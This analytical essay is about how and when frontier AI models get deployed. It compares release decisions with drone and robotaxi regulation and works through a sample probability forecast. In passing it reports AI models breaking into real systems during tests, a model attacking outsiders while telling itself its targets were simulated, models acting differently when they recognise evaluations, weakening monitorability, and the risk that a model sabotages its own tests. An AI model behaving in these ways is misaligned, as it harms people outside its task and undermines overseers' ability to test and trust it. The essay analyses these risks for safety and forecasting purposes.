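Three days later the White House published dates for its September accord with six companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

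### Who can refuse a release

No American agency can withhold a permit from an AI model the way the FAA can from a drone operator or California can from a robotaxi company. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the September accord keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path. An auditor hired under the accord might report that a company lacks evidence, but the published commitments do not give the auditor power to stop a release.

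The US government has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the centre's officials were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Testers who answer to politicians might be pressured either to pass a model or to fail it.

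For now, AI developers decide when to deploy their own models, as Waymo decides when to remove the specialist from a car, and outsiders learn little about the reasons. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by agencies or licensed organisations, and rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. If Congress passed such a law, slow approval could begin to delay AI models as it has delayed drones.

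### Whether a model can have an operating domain

A robotaxi company can prove that its cars are safe one city at a time, but there is no obvious way to divide up a general-purpose model's uses like this, because its users choose the tasks. The same model may write a wedding speech, repair a bank's software and answer a question about viruses within a few minutes.

Developers can approximate an operating domain by vetting customers or blocking certain requests. Mills reports that some people in the industry would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders access only through products for fields such as science or mathematics. Customers can set narrower limits. If a hospital uses a model only to draft discharge letters, and a doctor reads and signs each one, the hospital has one task to check. Evidence is therefore much easier to gather for a particular use than for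 a model as a whole.

The limits have to hold, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

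AISI researchers later recreated that situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Telling a model where its task ends is a much weaker barrier than a fence around a mine's trucks.

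### Distribution and use before release

Factories, depots and maps slowed Waymo's growth, and each year on the road produced evidence before the next expansion. An AI company with enough computing power can offer a new model to all its customers in a day. Its release is therefore gradual only if the company chooses to stage it, and a fault can reach millions of people before anyone notices it.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded. On cyber tests, AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a company withheld a model for a year because of its hacking ability, and the gap stayed at four to seven months,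 people could download a model with similar ability for the last five to eight months of that year. The restriction would still give defenders time to repair their software first.

Companies can also use AI models to write code and do research without releasing them, whereas an unfinished delivery drone earns its developer nothing. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A ban on public release would not have prevented that use.

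An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. Staff give internal models access to valuable systems, including the ones they use to build the next model.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is far shorter than the years drone companies waited for certificates. But if models improve as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, a few weeks' delay between each model and its successor could matter more than it would have for drones.

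### How quickly people notice failures

After a robotaxi crash there is usually a damaged car, a witness and a report to the regulator, but when an AI model does something wrong, the only evidence may be a few lines in a very large log. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because they did not include the relevant records.

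Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about that kind of incident, as long as Claude is good at recognising it, but it reveals little about harmful behaviour that does not involve the internet, such as a model deliberately introducing a subtle error into research code.

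Developers also use AI monitors to catch bad behaviour as it happens. Usually one model reads another's actions and written reasoning, and blocks whatever looks harmful. Auto GCAS could calculate when an F-16 was about to hit the ground, but nobody has an equally precise test for whether an action on a computer network is harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

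### Rivalry

AI companies, like armies at war, expect to lose something by waiting. The armies in Ukraine shortened their tests under that pressure, and the same pressure affects AI testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast development and rising computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models, so dangerous models might reach the public before anyone knew what they could do.

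But rivalry did not completely override caution in 2026. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after listing its shares in an offering that raised $81 billion, when it had strong reason to reassure investors about its growth. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The delays so far are short, lasting weeks or months, and the companies can reverse them. A company also loses less by delaying if it expects its rivals to slow down too.

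AI companies are closer to robotaxi companies than to armies in the risks they take by releasing an unproven system. Releasing an unproven model puts customers and many strangers at risk and may lead to lawsuits and new laws, whereas an army that fields an unproven munition mostly risks its own mission and the people near the target. AI companies therefore have similar reasons to robotaxi companies to set themselves a high standard. Those reasons are weaker when a company uses a model internally, because the public rarely learns of it.

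### What a safety case for an AI model can show

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is close to a safety case in form. In its section on misalignment, the report argues that models are unlikely to do catastrophic damage in high-stakes settings through aims or habits their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that known faults do little expected harm, and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

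Such an argument can be quite strong when a model is too weak to do the damage, because testers can measure weakness fairly directly. A model that cannot navigate a simple network, even after experts have tried hard to help it, is unlikely to take over a complicated one. Developers can also show that a particular control blocks a particular attack. As models improve, though, the evidence of weakness disappears, and more of the argument has to rest on how they will use their abilities.

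Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to argue that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on a direct assessment of the models' behaviour, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training methods and on an examination of the actual training. Together, these can justify "very unlikely" if they fail independently. If a single weakness, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, undermines several of them, the combined evidence is much weaker than it seems. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant flight software in 1993.

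The claim matters because the report describes its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 65%, the remaining risk is 2% × 35%, or 0.7%. If the first figure should be 10%, the risk is 3.5% with the same safeguards.

Tests that the model recognises are a serious problem for a safety case. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's narrower measure, cited in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), counts only cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the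 same post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Under the formula for failure-free tests, about 3,000 clean tests would normally rule out a rate of one serious failure in every 1,000 real tasks. But a model with that failure rate might behave perfectly in some of the tests because it recognises them.

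| Share of tests in which the model hides the fault | Chance that it passes 3,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3,000 |
| 43% | 18% | About 5,300 |
| 96% | 89% | 75,000 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

The two middle rows use the reported percentages under worst-case assumptions, so they are not estimates for Mythos 5.2. They show that more testing can compensate for moderate test awareness, but not for a model that detects every test. Dahm's aircraft had too many possible states to test, but it could not distinguish a test flight from a mission and deliberately change its behaviour.

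Some of the people and models that check the evidence are also not independent enough. The *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own tests. Outside auditors can't supply tests that haven't been invented, though they can check whether a company did what it says it did and whether its conclusions follow from the results.

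Collecting the evidence can itself be dangerous. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer relying on those tests would have had to wait up to about two months or proceed without some of its evidence.

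### How to state a forecast

A forecaster should first name the gate, meaning the decision that allows or stops a particular use. Without a named gate, a question like "Will AI be deployed by 2028?" has no clear answer.

| Gate | Who mainly decides | Example of a question with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Will Anthropic begin pre-training its delayed model by 31 March 2027? |
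| Internal use | Developer | Will Anthropic's wait before new models help build successors exceed 30 days in 2027? |
| Access for selected organisations | Developer | Will a leading company limit its best finished model to vetted customers for more than six months? |
| General release | Developer | Will the public be able to buy access to that model by the end of 2028? |
| Downloadable weights | Developer, who cannot reverse the decision | Will a downloadable model match Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber tests by the end of 2027? |
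| High-stakes use | Customer, insurer and any regulator | Will an American hospital let a model prescribe a drug without a doctor's approval? |

Evidence about one gate can be nearly useless for forecasting another. Fable 5's release in June 2026 is little help in predicting when hospitals will trust such a model with prescriptions. That decision depends on medical evidence, liability and possibly a regulator, so the long delays in civil aviation are a better guide to it than the two months Anthropic took.

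Capability and permission need separate forecasts because each has its own record of errors. Driverless car companies mostly misjudged capability, and AI forecasters have done better at it so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. They have also underestimated progress. As recently as August 2026, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November.

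The extrapolations behind the November forecast also give different dates for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, one with a median of February 2027 and another around mid-2028. Kapoor and colleagues raise a more basic doubt: AI has improved quickly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but when they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Forecasters should therefore specify the task in a capability forecast as precisely as they specify the gate in a release forecast.

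Forecasts about permission to deploy a system should allow for more than two outcomes. Mythos Preview was neither withheld nor freely available in April 2026, so neither "released" nor "not released" would have described it accurately. Forecasters should also predict scale separately, because a service can open to the public and stay far smaller than its owner predicted, as Waymo's did.

### An illustrative forecast

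Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that the public will be able to use a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and that a company will have built it by the end of 2027. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

She starts with the condition in Lifland and colleagues' forecast. She defines a substantial slowdown as one in which at least three leading companies stop training larger models for six months or more, so Anthropic's six-week delay does not count. She gives such a slowdown a 20% chance of happening before the end of 2027. "Plan A" is a proposal for an international slowdown in which countries could verify one another's conduct. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed it give it or something like it a 5–20% chance. A slowdown agreed among a few companies would be easier both to arrange and to break than a treaty.

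Without a slowdown she gives the capability a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and with one she gives it 15%. The overall chance is:

(80% × 60%) + (20% × 15%) = 51%

She then asks how widely the developer will have shared the model by the end of 2028, if it exists by the end of 2027. She considers general release with safeguards most likely, because that is how Fable 5 reached the public. She also sees a fair chance that no outsider gets access, because of the doubts Mills reported.

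| Widest access by the end of 2028 | If the model exists by the end of 2027 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, without special limits | 15% | 8% |
| Anyone, with safeguards that block or redirect some tasks | 45% | 23% |
| Selected organisations only | 20% | 10% |
| The developer only | 20% | 10% |
| No such model by the end of 2027 | – | 49% |

The chance that the public can use the model is 31%, about half the 60% she gave to the capability without a slowdown. Using that 60% as a forecast of public access would greatly overstate the chance. The 31% understates the chance that the model affects the world, because in another 20% of cases a company or its chosen partners would be using it.

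To estimate how much the lack of proof matters, she repeats the calculation assuming testers could reliably show that a safe model is safe. She thinks the chance of general access, if the model is built in time, would then rise from 60% to 85%. It would not reach 100% because developers would still withhold some models that were unsafe or too useful to criminals. The overall chance of public access would rise from 31% to 43%. The lack of proof therefore lowers that chance by about 13 percentage points before rounding, while the 49% chance that nobody builds the model in time remains the biggest obstacle. If she believed the models were really unsafe, she would expect better tests to raise public access by less, and perhaps even reduce it.

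New evidence should change only the part of the forecast it applies to. If a company showed in June 2027 that it had built such a model, the capability figure would rise to 100% and the chance of public access would rise from 31% to 60%, without any new evidence of safety. If AISI found a month later that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the capability figure would stay at 100%. The forecaster would move some of the probability from general release to the two restricted outcomes, and she would have to decide how much of it to assign to use inside the company, where the same fault could do harm without any release.
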